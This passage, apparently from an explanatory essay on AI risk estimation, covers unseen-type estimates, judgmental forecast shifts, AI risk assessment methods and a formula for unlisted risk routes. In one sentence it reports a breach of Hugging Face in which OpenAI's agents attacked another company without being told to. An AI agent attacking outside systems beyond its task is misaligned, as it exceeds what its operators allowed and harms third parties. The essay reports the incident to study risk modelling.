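The statisticians Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted studied a similar question about Shakespeare's vocabulary in 1976. His known works contain 884,647 words, and 14,376 words appear only once. If he had written one more word in the same way, the chance that he had never used it before would have been about 1.6%.

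Incidents are harder to classify than words. If an analyst sorts them all into "software", "hardware" and "people", no type will have occurred only once, and the estimate will be zero. The estimate will be 100% if she describes each incident in so much detail that every one is unique. The method also assumes that the next incident will come from the same process as the earlier ones, which is doubtful for AI because an agent that can work alone for days can fail in ways that an older chatbot couldn't. With only 40 incidents, the 25% estimate could easily be wrong by ten percentage points or more.

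A risk model may already include a type of danger that is new to the record. Before July 2026, for example, people had warned that AI models might use hacking skills on outsiders, although there may have been no large incident of that kind on record. Counting every newly recorded type as missing from the model would then overstate how many dangers the model omits.

The estimate's biggest limitation is that it doesn't measure severity. If new and familiar types of incident are equally likely to lead to catastrophe, a 25% chance of a new type makes the unlisted risk a third of the listed risk, since 25 is a third of 75. But people have prepared only for the familiar types, so incidents of new types may be more likely to become catastrophes. If they are 12 times as likely, the unlisted risk is four times the listed risk. A record of small incidents can't show which multiple is right.

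### Shifting the answer by judgement

Some forecasters skip these calculations and adjust the model's answer by an amount that seems reasonable. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, did this when the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model in December 2025. The model gave him a median date of late 2030 for AI that could fully automate programming. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly because the model might have unknown limitations and mistakes, and because a shortage of training data might slow progress in ways the model left out. Unforeseen difficulties tend to delay hard projects, so it made sense to choose a later date.

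The group's previous model had given December 2028 for a similar milestone, but Lifland had put his own median at 2030, which he later thought was closer to the truth. He made a smaller allowance for unknown errors this time because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. In April 2026 he and his colleagues brought their forecasts forward again, partly because of results from newer AI systems. That change doesn't show that his allowance was wrong, since it came from new evidence about AI rather than a search for mistakes in the model.

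A judgmental shift can account for things that no formula covers, such as how carefully people have checked a model. But nobody can tell whether a shift of 18 months is more reasonable than one of six months or five years. Forecasters are also too sure of their own ranges. In studies that Slovic and colleagues describe, people gave ranges they thought were 98% likely to contain the right answer, but 20% to 50% of the answers fell outside them. A forecaster who makes such shifts should therefore record them and check later whether they improved her forecasts.

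### Risk assessments for AI

Researchers have recently begun to adapt the methods of nuclear and space engineers to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, mainly addresses incompleteness by making the search for dangers more systematic. Assessors start from a classification of an AI system's features, including its abilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use, and ask what harm each could lead to. They trace causes forward from the system to possible harms and backward from possible harms to the system. They also record their evidence and assumptions so that other people can see where a route to harm might be missing.

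This should find dangers that an unstructured discussion would miss. But the method's overall figures cover only the risks the assessors examined, so readers still have to decide how much to add for the rest. A long, orderly report could even make the unexamined risks seem smaller than they are, just as the branches shown in the car experiment drew attention away from the missing ones.

Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, took a narrower approach in December 2025, building nine models of cyberattacks in which people misuse AI. Each model divides an attack into steps taken from a public catalogue of hackers' methods, and experts estimate how much AI helps with each step, based on its scores on hacking tests. Hackers have left a long record, so the catalogue probably covers most of their methods. The nine models can show how AI changes the risk from those attacks, but adding up those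 risks doesn't give the total risk from AI and hacking.

The breach of Hugging Face seven months later illustrates the difference. Nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack another company, so a model of criminals who use AI as a tool would not have covered it, however accurate its figures were. The omission isn't a mistake in the SaferAI models, which concern misuse, but it would be a mistake to treat them as a complete account of the danger.

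### The five routes again

When the analyst allowed for an overlooked obstacle on each of the five routes for the invented technology, her estimate fell from 18.5% to 13.2%. She now has to add the risk from routes that nobody has listed.

Let p be the risk from the listed routes and r the ratio of unlisted to listed risk. If r is 1, the unlisted routes are together as dangerous as the listed ones, so the chance of escaping them is also 86.8%. The chance of escaping both is 0.868 × 0.868, or about 75%, which leaves a risk of 25%. For other ratios, if the two groups of routes are independent,

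overall risk = 1 − (1 − p)^(1 + r)

This formula is more reliable than multiplying the risk by 1 + r, which works only for small probabilities. For a listed risk of 25% and a ratio of 4, multiplication gives an impossible 125%, while the formula gives 76%.

| Ratio of unlisted to listed risk | Listed routes at 18.5% | Listed routes at 13.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.5% | 13.2% |
| ¼ | 23% | 16% |
| 1 | 34% | 25% |
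| 4 | 64% | 51% |

The choice of ratio affects the total more than anything the analyst has learned about the listed routes. Finding an obstacle on every route lowers the total by at most 13 percentage points, while moving the ratio from a quarter to four raises it by about 35. Both ratios have some support, since a quarter is close to Ord's allowance for the unforeseen and the NASA guidelines include four as well as one. The example can't show which is right, because the technology in it is invented and has no record of similar systems.

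Forecasters can also use the formula to check adjustments they make by judgment. A forecaster who raises an estimate from 13.2% to about 20% is assuming that the unlisted routes are a little over half as dangerous as the listed ones. Unless she can think of a reason for that ratio, the higher estimate is unjustified.

Combining several corrections can count the same omission twice. Suppose the analyst takes a ratio of 4 from past models that had also overlooked obstacles. Those obstacles had already reduced the accident count behind the ratio. If she lowers her estimate from 18.5% to 13.2% to allow for such obstacles and then applies the ratio, she counts them twice and gets 51%. Applying the ratio to 18.5% gives 64%.

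Doubt about the model as a whole can cause the same problem. Suppose she uses a ratio of 1, which gives 25%, but thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is unsound, in which case she would estimate 40%. The formula for sound and unsound arguments then gives an overall estimate of 29%. But if half of her doubt came from the worry that the list was incomplete, the 25% already includes an allowance for that half. The chance that the model is unsound for some other reason, such as a false theory, is only 15%, and her estimate should be 27%.

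If her fallback figure were 2%, counting the omission twice would make the estimate too low instead, at 18% when it should be 21%. She can avoid both errors by writing down what each correction covers before choosing its size. If her fallback figure comes from a count of all past disasters, as with the dams, it already includes those whose causes nobody had listed.
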